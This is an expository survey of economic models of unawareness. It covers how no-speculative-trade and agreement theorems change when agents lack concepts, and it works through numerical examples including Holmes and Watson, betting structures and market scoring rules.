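By the theorem, if two agents have a positive common prior, there is no bet from which it is common certainty that both expect to gain. In a single finite state space, the converse also holds, so if no such bet exists, the agents have a common prior. Meier and Schipper note that the converse fails under unawareness, even in finite structures, as an example in the 2013 paper shows.

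An example with five states shows how it can fail. The top space has four states, one for each combination of whether n is true and whether agent 2 is aware of n. The space below it has one blank state, which specifies neither.

| State | Probability in agent 1's type | Probability in agent 2's type when he is aware |
|---|---|---|
| n, agent 2 aware | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| ¬n, agent 2 aware | 0.05 | 0.9 |
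| n, agent 2 unaware | 0.25 | 0 |
| ¬n, agent 2 unaware | 0.25 | 0 |

Agent 1 is aware of n and has the same type at all four top states. Agent 2's type gives probability 1 to the blank state wherever he is unaware of n. At the blank state, both agents' types give that state probability 1.

These agents have no common prior. Agent 1 has only one type in the top space, so a prior that averages her types must equal that type. Conditional on agent 2 being aware, that prior gives n probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, but it would have to give 0.1 to match agent 2's type.

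Suppose it were common certainty at some top state that both agents expect to gain from a bet. Agent 1 gives positive probability to the states where agent 2 is unaware, so both must expect to gain there too. At those states, agent 2 is certain of the blank state, so both must also expect to gain at the blank state. But at the blank state both agents are certain of that state, so they can't both expect to gain, because whatever one wins the other loses.

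In a single state space, the two could get around this. They could bet on n at even odds, each staking 1, when agent 2 is aware of it, and agent 1 could promise him a small payment, say 0.1, when he isn't. When he is aware, each expects to gain 0.8 from the bet. Agent 1 therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 overall.

In the lattice, the promise would have to appeal to agent 2 at the blank state. He pictures agent 1 there as also having only the blank state in mind. She would then see a certain loss of 0.1 and no chance of offsetting it by winning the bet, because the blank state doesn't mention n.

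An economist who finds no commonly certain bets therefore can't infer that the agents have a common prior. The agents may disagree sharply about n but be unable to build a bet on it that holds at every level of their reasoning about each other. That inference would require some further condition on awareness.

### Infinitely many states

The finite theorem does not cover many ordinary economic models, including any in which a price can take every value in an interval. Meier and Schipper see their extension to infinite structures partly as a check that the original theorem did not depend on finiteness. They also say that people are especially likely to be unaware of something when there is a lot to be aware of.

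Their version still assumes a positive common prior, and adds conditions on the lattice, the spaces and the trade:

- The lattice is well-founded, meaning that every nonempty collection of spaces has a minimal member. The first step of the proof needs this to find the space S.
- Each space is compact and Hausdorff. The closed interval from 0 to 1 is a simple example. Compactness keeps the possible gains and losses in each space within finite bounds.
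- Projections and types vary continuously from state to state, and so does v. Together with the other conditions, this makes the set C closed, so that its part in S forms a well-behaved single-space model of its own.

The proof then applies a theorem of Yossi Feinberg (2000) to that single-space model, in place of the sum in step 4.

Continuity allows a payoff that jumps, such as the return on government debt when a currency union breaks up, because a space may consist of separate pieces, as Meier and Schipper point out. One piece can contain the states where the union survives and another the states where it collapses. The return can then be continuous within each piece and still be much lower in the second.

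Meier and Schipper think the compactness condition may not be necessary, because a positive common prior already limits each agent to countably many types in a space. They keep the condition because it simplifies the argument and may help with later results that drop positivity. Existing theorems that don't assume positivity, such as Feinberg's, show only that commonly certain gains are absent at *some* states. Meier and Schipper wanted a result about all states, because an economist would want to know whether people speculate anywhere in the model.

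Requiring the ordering to be well-founded rules out some models with infinitely many basic facts. Suppose the facts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the modeler forms a space for every subset of them, as in the three-fact example. She can then remove fact 1 from the full vocabulary, then fact 2, then fact 3, without ever reaching a last space. The spaces in this sequence have no minimal member, so the theorem doesn't cover her model. One way to meet the condition is to keep only the full vocabulary and the finite ones. These still form a complete lattice, and every nonempty collection of them has a minimal member. But then no agent in the model can have infinitely many concepts and still lack one.

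## Weakening the link between levels of awareness

Under the condition Projections Preserve Posteriors, an agent gives an event the same probability at a state and at every projection of that state that can express the event. The family doctor's picture of the specialist must therefore include her opinion, even if it leaves out the test behind it. The economist Spyros Galanis dropped this condition because someone who has never thought of the test may also not realize that the specialist has learned anything.

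### Holmes, Watson and the dog

The main example in *Unawareness of Theorems* concerns a possible break-in at a stable. The stable's dog always barks at an intruder and sometimes barks at nothing. Holmes has thought about the dog but Watson hasn't, so Watson's state space contains only the states "intruder" and "no intruder".

| State | Prior | Holmes's probability of no intruder | Watson's |
|---|---|---|---|
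| Intruder, barking | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No intruder, barking | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No intruder, silence | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Intruder (lower space) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No intruder (lower space) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No state contains both an intruder and a silent dog, so anyone with the upper vocabulary can use the theorem "if the dog did not bark, there was no intruder". Watson could have heard the silence as well as Holmes did, but he is unaware of the theorem that would let him draw a conclusion from it. He therefore lacks knowledge about something he can express.

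Projections Preserve Posteriors rules this structure out. The two upper states without an intruder project to the same lower state, where Holmes can have only one type. That type would have to give "no intruder" probability 1/3 to match one upper state and probability 1 to match the other. The usual remedy is to split the lower state according to what Holmes believes. Watson would then think that Holmes might know whether there was an intruder, though Watson couldn't say how. Galanis accepts that this is reasonable for a famous detective, but he also wants to describe two ordinary people, one of whom is sure that the other has no way of knowing.

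Another option is to split the state and let Watson be wrongly certain that Holmes doesn't know. Galanis objects that a model with false beliefs allows every kind of mistake, including ones unrelated to unawareness. This option would also leave Holmes and Watson without a positive common prior. Watson has only one type in the lower space, so any prior there must equal that type, which gives no weight to the state where Holmes knows.

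### The weaker conditions

For possibility sets, Galanis keeps five of the six conditions and drops the preservation of knowledge. For types, he keeps confinement and the conditions that projections add no awareness and that removing only words an agent lacks leaves her type unchanged. He replaces Projections Preserve Posteriors with two weaker requirements. First, if an agent's vocabulary covers a poorer space S, her type at the projection to S lies on S. Second, if an agent has the same type at two states, she also has the same type at their projections.

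These conditions put few limits on the probabilities at the lower level. The main one is that an agent can't rule out a lower state if she gives positive probability to one of its richer versions. In the stable example, Holmes has the same type at both barking states, so the conditions require him to have the same type at "intruder" and "no intruder", which makes him ignorant in the lower space too.

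The drawback is that "Holmes knows there was no intruder" is no longer an event of the lattice. If it were, its truth at the silent state would have to match its truth at the projection, where Holmes doesn't know. Galanis therefore defines each event as a subset of a single space and gives each space its own knowledge operator. A property he calls Awareness Leads to Knowledge connects the operators. If an agent knows E in a poorer description, she also knows it in every richer version of that description, but the converse can fail.

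Someone with a poor vocabulary can therefore underestimate what others know but can't overestimate it. Galanis imagines a man in a windowless basement while it rains outside. One observer knows that the basement has a computer connected to an outdoor camera, and that the man knows this too, so this observer knows that the man knows it is raining. Another observer has never thought of a computer there, and knows that the man doesn't know it is raining.

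In a standard model the two observers couldn't both know these things, because an agent can only know what is true. Galanis avoids the contradiction by judging each claim within the claimant's own space. This works formally, but the second observer is still wrong in the ordinary sense and could lose money by acting on his view.

### The common state space and what people agree about

To recover an agreement theorem, Galanis looks for a vocabulary that everyone can rely on. The common state space at a state is the richest space for which it is common knowledge, at that state, that everyone is aware of it. It is the meet of the spaces the agents use, the spaces they think others may use, and so on through every chain of reasoning. In the stable example, this is Watson's space. For the owner and the buyer in the previous section, it is S_s, which describes only sales, because each thinks the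 other has only that space in mind.

The agreement result in *Unawareness of Theorems* assumes a common prior on the top space, with its marginals as priors on the poorer spaces. If it is common knowledge that the agents' posteriors for an event, as described in the common state space, are q_1 and q_2, then q_1 = q_2. The proof uses the fact that the common state space contains a self-evident event that each agent's possibility sets partition, and sums over the cells as in Aumann's proof.

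This is weaker than the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues. Under their condition, an agent's posterior in the common state space is also her posterior at the true state, but without it the two can differ. On the silent night, it is common knowledge that Holmes and Watson both give "no intruder" probability 1/2 in the lower description, but at the true state Holmes gives it probability 1.

Holmes would gladly bet on "no intruder" at even odds, and Watson would be indifferent. Holmes would even accept a bet that pays him 1 if there was no intruder and costs him 1.5 if there was one. Watson expects to gain 0.25 from taking the other side, and thinks that Holmes expects to lose 0.25.

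*Unawareness of Theorems* describes this as a failure of the no-trade theorems. In the sale of the firm, the buyer and the owner disagreed about how much the firm could be worth, whereas Holmes and Watson agree about what the bet pays in each lower state and disagree only about the probabilities. The example doesn't contradict the no-speculative-trade theorem, though, because it is not common knowledge that both expect to gain.

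### Bets that are commonly known to favour everyone

In 2018, Galanis showed that this form of the no-trade result doesn't need Projections Preserve Posteriors. If the agents have a positive common prior, it can't be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from a particular bet on the common state space. He assumes that agents give positive probability to every state in their possibility sets, so common knowledge and common certainty coincide here. The proof sums only over states in the common state space, so it never compares an agent's beliefs at different levels.

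He also proved a converse, using a condition called Enlargements Preserve Common Priors. To check the condition, a modeler does the following:

1. Find the common state space for each state of the top space.
2. Within it, find the smallest self-evident event containing that state's projection.
3. Treat this event as an ordinary single-space model, and ask whether the agents have a common prior that gives weight to all of its states.
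4. If the answer is yes in every case, check that the whole structure has a positive common prior. The condition fails only if it doesn't.

When the condition holds and the agents have no positive common prior, there is a bet and a state at which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from the bet. The condition always holds in a single space, because the priors for separate self-evident events can be averaged into one prior.

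This is compatible with the 2013 finding that agents can lack a common prior and still have no such bet. In the five-state version of that finding, agent 1 can't rule out that agent 2 is unaware of n, so the common state space contains only the blank state. The agents trivially have a common prior there but have none in the top space, so Enlargements Preserve Common Priors fails. Galanis explains the example in the 2013 paper the same way.

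The condition isn't much help as a test, though, because it almost restates the converse. By a 1998 theorem of Dov Samet, step 3 fails for some event exactly when a commonly known bet exists, so Enlargements Preserve Common Priors holds exactly when the structure has either a commonly known bet or a positive common prior. The theorem is more useful for locating the problem. Disagreements that exist only above the common state space can't support a commonly known bet, so looking for such bets can't reveal them.

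### A bet that favours both agents at every state

Under unawareness, a bet may favour everyone at every state without this being common knowledge, and Galanis's first example shows that the difference matters a great deal. It doesn't arise in a single-space model with partitions, where whatever holds at every state is common knowledge.

The four spaces are a top space, two middle spaces A and B that are not ordered relative to each other, and a bottom space. Each has states 1, 2 and 3, and every projection preserves the number. In each space, the common prior gives each state probability 1/3. Agent 1 is always aware of everything the state can describe but has no information, so he considers all three numbers possible. Agent 2's awareness varies, as the table shows. The bet pays agent 1 the amounts 1, −1.5 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and agent 2 receives the negative of each amount.

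| True state in the top space | Agent 2's space | Agent 2 considers possible | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Top | 2 | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | B | 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Agent 1 expects to win (1 − 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1/6. At states 1 and 3, agent 2 gives equal probability to losing 1 and winning 1.5, so he expects to win 1/4. At state 2, he knows that he will win 1.5.

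Both therefore expect to gain at every state of the top space, though they can't both be right on average. Agent 2's expected gains average 2/3, but under the common prior his expected loss is 1/6.

Both agents even know that both expect to gain, but the next level of knowledge is missing. Suppose the true state is 1. Agent 2 thinks agent 1 has the vocabulary of A and no information, and so can't rule out state 3 of A. At that state, agent 2 is aware of only the bottom space and considers all three numbers possible, so he expects to lose 1/6. Agent 2 therefore doesn't know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 expects to gain. The common state space is the bottom one, where agent 1 expects to gain 1/6 and agent 2 expects to lose 1/6.

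Projections Preserve Posteriors fails at state 2. In the top space, agent 2 is certain of 2, so he should also be certain of it at state 2 of A, but there he gives 1 and 2 equal probability. Correcting that type alone would violate introspection, because at state 1 of A he would still give probability 1/2 to a state where he has a different type.

The example also depends on what counts as a prior. Heifetz and colleagues require the averaging equation to hold in each space for every event the space can express, including events from poorer spaces. Galanis requires it in each space only for types that lie on that same space. The two definitions agree under Projections Preserve Posteriors, but they differ in this example. At the three top states, agent 2 assigns probabilities 1/2, 0 and 0 to the number 1. These average 1/6, but the number's prior probability is 1/3, so the uniform weights are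 not a prior for agent 2 under the definition of Heifetz and colleagues. If they were, his expected gains would have to average −1/6, and he couldn't expect to gain everywhere.

Galanis also considers flattening a structure like this by describing every possibility set in the top space. Agent 2's possibility sets would then be {1, 2}, {2} and {2, 3}, as in Geanakoplos's models of faulty information processing. Under the single-space definition, it would be common knowledge that both agents expect to gain, because the flattened model leaves out what agent 2 thinks agent 1 thinks he is aware of.

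### When awareness carries information

Agent 2's vocabulary is limited to that of A only when the true state is 1. An outsider who knew his vocabulary could therefore work out the state. Agent 2 can't do this, because he can't conceive of having the vocabulary he lacks. He believes he would have the same thoughts at states 1 and 2, and gives each probability 1/2.

Galanis's Conditional Independence rules out this situation. It requires an agent's type to equal the prior conditional on both her information and her own level of awareness:

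t_i(s)(E) = P(E | her information at s, and her awareness being what it is at s).

Her type already reflects her information, so the condition means that an outsider who knows her type learns nothing more from her level of awareness about the events she can express. In the example, conditioning on agent 2's awareness as well would make him certain of the state when it is 1 or 3. His expected payoffs at states 1, 2 and 3 would then be −1, 1.5 and −1, which average −1/6, and he would refuse the bet at states 1 and 3.

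If every agent satisfies Conditional Independence under a common prior, no bet on the bottom space can favour everyone at every state. This is because each agent's information and awareness together partition the top space into cells, and the agent's expectations across those cells average to the prior expectation.

Galanis proved that Projections Preserve Posteriors implies Conditional Independence for any prior of the agent. The stable example shows that the converse fails. Holmes's and Watson's awareness is constant across the upper states, so it can't carry any information, yet Holmes's beliefs violate Projections Preserve Posteriors. Holmes accepts the bet at 1 to 1.5 only on the silent night. When the dog barks, he expects to lose 2/3, so the bet doesn't favour both men at every state.

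Conditional Independence also rules out speculation in a type of game that Geanakoplos studied. Each player can guarantee a certain average payoff by sticking to an initial allocation, and no other way of playing leaves everyone at least as well off on average. If the players have a common prior and all satisfy Conditional Independence, then in equilibrium they stick to the allocation at every top state. Galanis's definition of equilibrium also requires each player to understand his own payoffs correctly, even if he misunderstands why the others act as they do.

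For this result, a player can instead satisfy path-independence, which requires his possible levels of awareness below any given level to form a single sequence, each richer than the last. Galanis gives the example of someone who may learn relativity, which requires both mathematics and physics. Path-independence fails if he has only the mathematics in some situations and only the physics in others. Agent 2 fails it in the same way, because A and B both lie below the top space and neither includes the other.

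### Different priors without a bet that always favours both

In Galanis's second example, the agents have no common prior. The top space has states a, b, c and d, where a and b project to x, and c and d project to y.

| Top state | Projects to | Probability in agent 1's type | Agent 2's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | 1/8 | Unaware of the upper vocabulary; gives x and y 1/2 each |
| b | x | 1/2 | Certain of b |
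| c | y | 1/4 | Certain of c |
| d | y | 1/8 | Unaware of the upper vocabulary; gives x and y 1/2 each |

Agent 1 has the same type at all four top states. On the bottom space his only possible prior is (5/8, 3/8), and agent 2's is (1/2, 1/2), so they have no common prior. But no bet on x and y favours both agents at every top state. At b, agent 2 knows that x is true, so he must win at x. At c he knows that y is true, so he must also win at y, which means agent 1 would lose either way.

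There is still a bet that is commonly known to favour both agents. Suppose agent 1 receives 1 at x and pays 1.1 at y. In the bottom space, agent 1 expects 5/8 − 1.1 × 3/8, or about 0.21, and agent 2 expects 0.05. The bottom space is the common state space, so these expectations are common knowledge at every top state.

That includes b, where agent 2 knows that he will lose 1 and so would turn the bet down. The common knowledge at b describes his beliefs in a vocabulary that can't express everything he has learned. Without Projections Preserve Posteriors, common knowledge that both agents expect to gain in the common state space doesn't guarantee that both are willing to bet.

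Both agents satisfy Conditional Independence relative to their own priors, so this condition doesn't guarantee a bet that favours both everywhere. Projections Preserve Posteriors is enough to guarantee one if the agents have no common prior on the bottom space. By Samet's theorem, there is then a bet from which both expect to gain at every bottom state, and Projections Preserve Posteriors ensures that they have the same expectations at all the richer states.

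Different priors can also lead to trade when people become aware of something together. In another of Galanis's examples, two people give x and y probability 1/2 each, and each person is due half of a fixed sum whether x or y occurs. A new concept then splits y in two, and their priors for the two parts differ. At one of the new states, both rule out the same part of y, so one gives x probability 4/5 and the other gives it 2/3. It is common knowledge that both would prefer to exchange some of their claims, although their original division was efficient. Projections Preserve Posteriors would prevent this. So would a common state space containing only x and y, because it would not be common knowledge that both had acquired the new concept.

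### The effect on the value of information

In a standard model, free information never harms a single decision-maker, because she can ignore it. In 2015, Galanis showed that it can harm someone whose awareness varies. For instance, with no information and constant awareness, agent 2 in the first example would expect to lose 1/6 on the bet, so he would decline it and keep 0. With the information and varying awareness he has in the example, he accepts the bet at every state and loses 1/6 on average.

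Public information can be harmful even in a standard model with many people. If everyone learns whose house will burn down before anyone has bought insurance, nobody can insure against the fire. Standard results imply that public information hurts everyone when risk-averse people would otherwise be fully insured. Galanis (2016), in *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness*, gives examples in which it instead makes some people strictly better off at the expense of others. Everyone in these examples has the same information and the same awareness, but people make different mistakes about what their awareness reveals. Conditional Independence is enough to restore the standard result.

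The losses from information and the bets seem to have a common source. *Trade and the value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2013), an earlier working paper, traced both to the same two errors in processing information.

### When to keep the strong condition

The choice depends largely on what the poorer states are supposed to describe. Belardinelli and Schipper derive the preservation of knowledge, the counterpart of Projections Preserve Posteriors for possibility sets, in their model with implicit knowledge. They need only two mild conditions on awareness:

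- At a projection to a space within her vocabulary, an agent is aware of everything that space can express.
- Removing words that she lacks doesn't change her awareness.

Their model already includes the more substantial assumption that implicit information projects from richer states to poorer ones. Holmes's information violates this assumption, because he has different information when the dog is silent than when it barks, even though the two states have the same projection. So the disagreement with Galanis is mainly about information, and only indirectly about awareness.

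A modeler should keep the strong condition when a poorer state records what each person actually believes in a smaller vocabulary, as with the family doctor who has seen many of the specialist's cases. The condition is also useful when the analysis needs "she knows E" to be an event, or needs commonly known posteriors to be the agents' actual posteriors. Keeping it usually requires more lower states.

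Dropping the condition is better when a poorer state represents how the situation looks to someone who can't imagine that others have learned anything from the missing concept, as may be true of strangers with different training. The modeler should then check Conditional Independence separately, especially if an agent's awareness varies from state to state. If Conditional Independence fails, a common prior in Galanis's sense still rules out commonly known gains from a bet, but the agents may, at every state, expect to gain from betting against each other.

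When it isn't clear which description fits, the modeler can look for two top states that project to the same lower state but imply different beliefs there. If the less aware person would think "she may know something, though I can't say what", splitting the lower state is the right fix. If he would be sure that she knows nothing, the split would give him a thought he doesn't have, and Galanis's weaker conditions describe him better.

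## What happens when agents announce beliefs or suspect they are missing something

In the sale of the firm, the owner values it at 80 and is certain that the buyer values it at 90. Suppose the buyer offers him 95. He would gladly accept, but he can't explain the offer, because someone who values a firm at 90 shouldn't pay 95 for it. He may suspect that she has thought of something he hasn't. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their model describes beliefs at a single moment and has no rule for what the owner believes after an offer he considered impossible.

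### Agreeing by taking turns

Two agents who are aware of everything and have a common prior and finite partitions will agree if they keep telling each other their posteriors, even if they don't give their reasons. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved this in *We Can't Disagree Forever*.

In Aumann's example with one missing level of knowledge, states 1 to 4 are equally likely, the event is {1,4}, and the true state is 1. Agent 1 has the cells {1,2} and {3,4}, and agent 2 has {1,2,3} and {4}.

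1. Agent 1 announces 1/2. She would do so in any state, so agent 2 learns nothing.
2. Agent 2 announces 1/3. In state 4 he would have announced 1, so both can rule out state 4.
3. Agent 1 announces 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now have announced 0, so both can rule out state 3.
4. Agent 2 is left with {1,2} and announces 1/2.

Agent 1's second announcement repeats her first, but agent 2 learns something from it because the two have ruled out state 4 in the meantime. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which the agents repeat their conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they therefore count a dialogue as over only when neither agent will change their mind again.

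In the proof, each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. With finite partitions, this can happen only finitely many times. Once announcements rule out no more states, the agents' posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

The agents may agree on a less accurate number than they would reach by pooling their information. Suppose agent 2's cells were {1,3} and {2,4}. Both agents would announce 1/2 in every state and learn nothing, although their combined information identifies the state. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. In this example, almost any small change to the prior would give each agent a different posterior in each cell, so the announcements would reveal the cells.

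### A price that a trader can't explain

All this assumes that a listener can work out what the speaker would have announced in every state. A trader who has never heard of interest rates can't do this when another trader sells because he expects rates to rise. *Updating Awareness and Information Aggregation* (Galanis and Kotronis, 2021) extends the 1982 result to traders who are unaware in this way.

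In the main example, an asset pays 1 if a company merges and 0 otherwise. There are three equally likely states. In state 1 the merger goes ahead. In state 2 the authorities arrest the chief executive before he can engage in insider trading, which also prevents the merger. In state 3 the insider trading takes place. The top space describes both the merger and the insider trading, two middle spaces each describe one of them, and the bottom space describes neither. Each space has its own copy of the three states.

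| True state | Trader 1 considers possible | Trader 2 considers possible | Trader 2 is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | Merger only |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Insider trading only |

Trader 1 is aware of both at every top state. But in the three poorer spaces he has no information, so anyone reasoning in one of them expects him to value the asset at 1/3.

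The traders use a market scoring rule, a procedure from prediction markets. A market maker posts a price, and the traders take turns replacing it. Once they stop, each trader receives, for every turn,

(previous price − true value)² − (new price − true value)².

A trader who thinks only about the current turn does best by announcing the value she expects, so each price is an honest announcement. Suppose the true state is 1.

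1. The market maker has no information and posts 1/3.
2. Trader 1 considers states 1 and 3 possible and announces 1/2.
3. Trader 2 can't explain this price, because in the merger space trader 1 would have announced 1/3. She moves to the top space, the only richer one, where 1/2 is what trader 1 would announce in states 1 and 3. Her own information rules out 3, so she announces 1.
4. Trader 1 works out that she would have announced 0 in state 3, so he also announces 1.

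Trader 2 valued the asset at 1/2 before trader 1 spoke, so she had no objection to the price, but she was puzzled that a trader with no information had chosen it. If she had ignored this, she would have kept announcing 1/2. Trader 1 could have inferred the true state from that and announced 1, and the two would never have agreed.

If trader 2 had spoken first, the prices would still have been 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, but she would have stayed in the merger space until she heard trader 1 announce 1.

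### The smallest enlargement that works

Let F(S) be the set of states in S in which each speaker would have made exactly the announcements they have made so far. After each announcement, a trader updates by the following general rule.

1. If some of the states she considers possible are in F(S), where S is her current space, she keeps those and drops the rest.
2. If none are, she moves to a richer space S' where some extension of her original possibility set is in F(S'). The move must be minimal, so no space between S and S' would also have worked.
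3. Her new possibility set contains the states of S' that extend her original possibility set and belong to F(S').

Galanis and Kotronis prove that an announcement makes a trader more aware only if she comes to share more vocabulary with the speaker. If their shared vocabulary stayed the same, she could describe the speaker's beliefs just as well in her old space as in the new one, and could already explain the announcement there. Under a mild condition, she also gains no concept that the speaker lacks. In the example, trader 2 learns about insider trading, which trader 1 was already aware of.

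The rule doesn't always determine which space she moves to, because two richer spaces can both be minimal if neither includes the other. The modeler then has to choose between them. Galanis and Kotronis also require generalized reflexivity at every stage, so the choice can't lead her to rule out the truth.

With these assumptions, the traders eventually agree. The proof uses a minimal space, like the proof of the no-speculative-trade theorem.

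1. The sets F(S) can only lose states. There are finitely many states, so these sets eventually stop changing. In the top space, F always contains the true state.
2. Choose a space S where F(S) is still nonempty but F is empty in every poorer space. Call the remaining set R.
3. At a state in R, each trader's possibility set lies in S or a poorer space, by confinedness. No poorer space can explain the announcements, so her possibility set lies in R. The possibility sets of each trader therefore partition R.
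4. Each trader announces the same number at every state in R, since otherwise R would shrink further. Averaging over her cells shows that this number is the expected payoff given R, which is the same for every trader.

### When the agreed price is also correct

The traders could still agree on the wrong price, as in the case where both agents announced 1/2 forever. Michael Ostrovsky's 2012 notion of separability excludes this. A security is separable unless, under some prior, every trader announces the same number v at every top state with positive weight even though the security pays something other than v in at least one of those states.

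Galanis and Kotronis assume that the traders could identify the payoff by pooling their information. They prove that if the security is separable once the announcements have settled, the agreed price is its true value. Separability at the start isn't enough, because the security may stop being separable when awareness changes.

In a standard model, a security that pays 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere is separable. In a lattice, such a security may not be separable, because one state of the bottom space can represent several top states. Suppose the bottom space has one state for 1 and 4 and another for 2 and 3, and the traders have the crossing cells from the earlier case. The price of a security that pays in only one bottom state then stays at 1/2 forever. The merger example avoids this problem because each bottom state has only one top state above it.

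### How much a surprise can teach

The merger example violates Projections Preserve Posteriors. At state 1 in the top space, trader 1 gives states 1 and 3 probability 1/2 each, but at that state's projection in the merger space he gives each of the three states probability 1/3.

Under the stronger condition, Projections Preserve Posteriors, nobody would have been surprised. The payoff depends only on what the bottom space can express, so trader 1 would expect the same payoff at the true state and at its projection. Trader 2 always considers that projection possible, so she could explain his announcement. The same holds after each later announcement. Agents who satisfy the condition can therefore reach agreement about securities of this kind without anyone becoming more aware.

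But the firm's value depends on concepts that the buyer and the owner don't share. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Galanis and Kotronis assume that the bottom space determines the payoff. Their updating rule still gives an answer. Suppose the buyer announces her valuation of 100. The owner expected her to announce 90, so he moves to the top space, becomes aware of the innovation, and values the firm at 90. The buyer expected him to revise his valuation to 100, so his announcement of 90 makes her aware of the lawsuit, and she lowers her valuation to 90. Neither now expects to gain from a sale at that price.

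This fills the gap in the static model, but it requires the owner to infer a lot. He hears a number that is 10 too high and works out that there is an innovation worth 20 with probability 1/2. He can do this only because the modeler has supplied exactly one richer space. A real owner might conclude only that he is missing something. Galanis and Kotronis accept that their conditions are strong, but point out that assuming full awareness and a commonly known information structure is even stronger.

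### Knowing that something is missing

KU introspection rightly prevents an agent from knowing that she is unaware of a specific event. But the lattice also prevents her from suspecting, in general, that she is missing something. By stationarity, at every state she considers possible, her possibility set lies in that state's own space, so she is aware of everything that any of those states can describe.

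A modeler could add "there is a relevant fact I haven't thought of" to the list of basic facts, like the "something else" in de Canson's example of the wrapped book. But the lattice would treat this like any other fact, so the modeler would have to connect it to the agent's actual unawareness separately.

Halpern and Rêgo add quantifiers to Fagin and Halpern's model, which makes the connection part of the logic. If u_d r means that the 1940s doctor is unaware of AIDS, then ∃x u_d x means that there is something he is unaware of. The second formula doesn't contain r, so he can know it without having the concept of AIDS.

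In the first version of the model, the doctor couldn't be unsure whether he was missing anything. The language was the same at every state, and he was aware of the same sentences at every state he considered possible, so he was either missing something at all of those states or missing nothing at any of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* removes this restriction by letting the language vary between states. Suppose the doctor is aware only of p and considers two states possible, one whose language contains only p and another whose language contains p and r. He is missing nothing at the first state and something at the second, so he is unsure whether he is missing anything. The r stands in for whatever he might be missing, and he doesn't need to know what it means.

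In *Object-based unawareness*, Board and Chung (2022) model people as unaware of objects rather than events. Meier and Schipper illustrate the difference with a mould. In the lattice, an agent may be unaware of the event "penicillium rubens has antibiotic properties", while in Board and Chung's model she would be unaware of penicillium rubens itself. She could still believe that some mould has antibiotic properties, because that sentence doesn't mention any particular mould.

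According to a seminar abstract for *Object-Based Unawareness*, its logic can express that a person is unsure whether someone else has thought of something he hasn't. The owner is in this position when the buyer offers 95. In a 2021 companion paper, also called *Object-based unawareness*, Board and Chung give a complete set of axioms and verify that their agents satisfy the usual introspection conditions for unawareness. So a model can let an agent suspect that she is missing something without letting her know exactly what it is.

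*Two models of unawareness* (Board, Chung and Schipper, 2009) directly compares Board and Chung's approach with the lattice. Schipper has also studied discovery in games. According to Galanis and Kotronis's description of his 2018 work, a player who becomes more aware by watching others then plays a different game, and the process settles when nobody discovers anything new. This work describes how awareness grows, whereas the quantified models describe what people believe while they only suspect that their awareness could grow.

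### Whether suspicion stops trade

At least one form of speculation is impossible whether or not agents suspect they are missing something, according to Meier and Schipper's summary of a result by Board and Chung. Board and Chung prove a no-speculative-trade theorem for finite spaces under each of two assumptions: that every agent is certain there is nothing she is unaware of ("living in denial"), and that every agent is certain there is something she is unaware of ("living under paranoia").

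The two assumptions are opposite extremes, so the theorem doesn't depend on people being naive about their own limits. But neither describes the owner, who is merely unsure. The earlier no-speculative-trade theorem also didn't rule out a trade between him and the buyer.

Simon Grant and John Quiggin addressed that trade in 2013. As Meier and Schipper report their argument, people have become aware of new things before and can see that others differ in awareness, so they should infer by induction that they may be unaware of something now. If they also follow a precautionary principle, they may be reluctant to make speculative trades.

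The inductive step seems right. The buyer is certain that the owner has overlooked the innovation, so it would be odd if she never wondered whether she had overlooked something herself. The precautionary step is less clear, because it doesn't specify how cautious she should be. She expects to gain 10 at a price of 90, so she would refuse only if she wanted a margin of more than 10 for unknown problems. The same margin could make her refuse trades that would benefit both sides, such as buying insurance.

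Her caution could depend on what the owner does. At a price of 90, she expects him to accept whether or not he knows something she doesn't. If he offered to sell at 85, she couldn't explain the offer, since she thinks he values the firm at 90. That would be a much better reason to suspect a hidden problem than the fact that she has missed things before.

### Whether aware traders share what they have thought of

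The traders in Galanis and Kotronis's model reveal their valuations because the scoring rule pays them to. In an ordinary market, a trader with an extra concept may do better by keeping it to herself. Schipper and Zhou study when she would share it in *Insiders Trading on Unknown Unknowns*. Their draft of 20 April 2021 is marked preliminary and incomplete, so its results may have changed.

The model belongs to the same family as Albert Kyle's 1989 model, in which traders submit schedules of how much they would buy at each price. The asset's value is v + w + c, where v and w are independent random amounts with mean zero and c is a constant. These could be items on a firm's balance sheet. The model has four levels of awareness.

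| Level | Value the trader has in mind | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | A shift in the average value and some of the risk |
| 2 | v + c | Some of the risk |
| 3 | v + w | A shift in the average value |
| 4 | v + w + c | Nothing |

Everyone receives an equally precise private signal, so differences in behaviour come from awareness, not better information. Traders also form beliefs about each other's awareness within their own vocabularies. Suppose levels 1 to 4 make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. A level 2 trader can't conceive of w, so she sees level 3 traders as level 1 and level 4 traders as level 2. She therefore thinks 60% of traders are at level 1 and 40% at level 2, which is the marginal of the true distribution.

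No price forces these traders to become more aware, because an unaware trader can always attribute an odd price to noise traders, who buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Schipper and Zhou treat their equilibrium as a prediction for the medium run, because over a very long time a trader might notice from the statistics that her beliefs are biased. Noise also makes it much harder for traders to reach agreement in the way Galanis and Kotronis describe, since the traders in their model learn new concepts only from prices they can't explain.

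Prices become more precise when a larger share of traders is informed, but less precise when a larger share is aware of the extra risk w. Traders who are aware of w respond less to price changes, and if w is risky enough compared with v, they may even buy more as the price rises.

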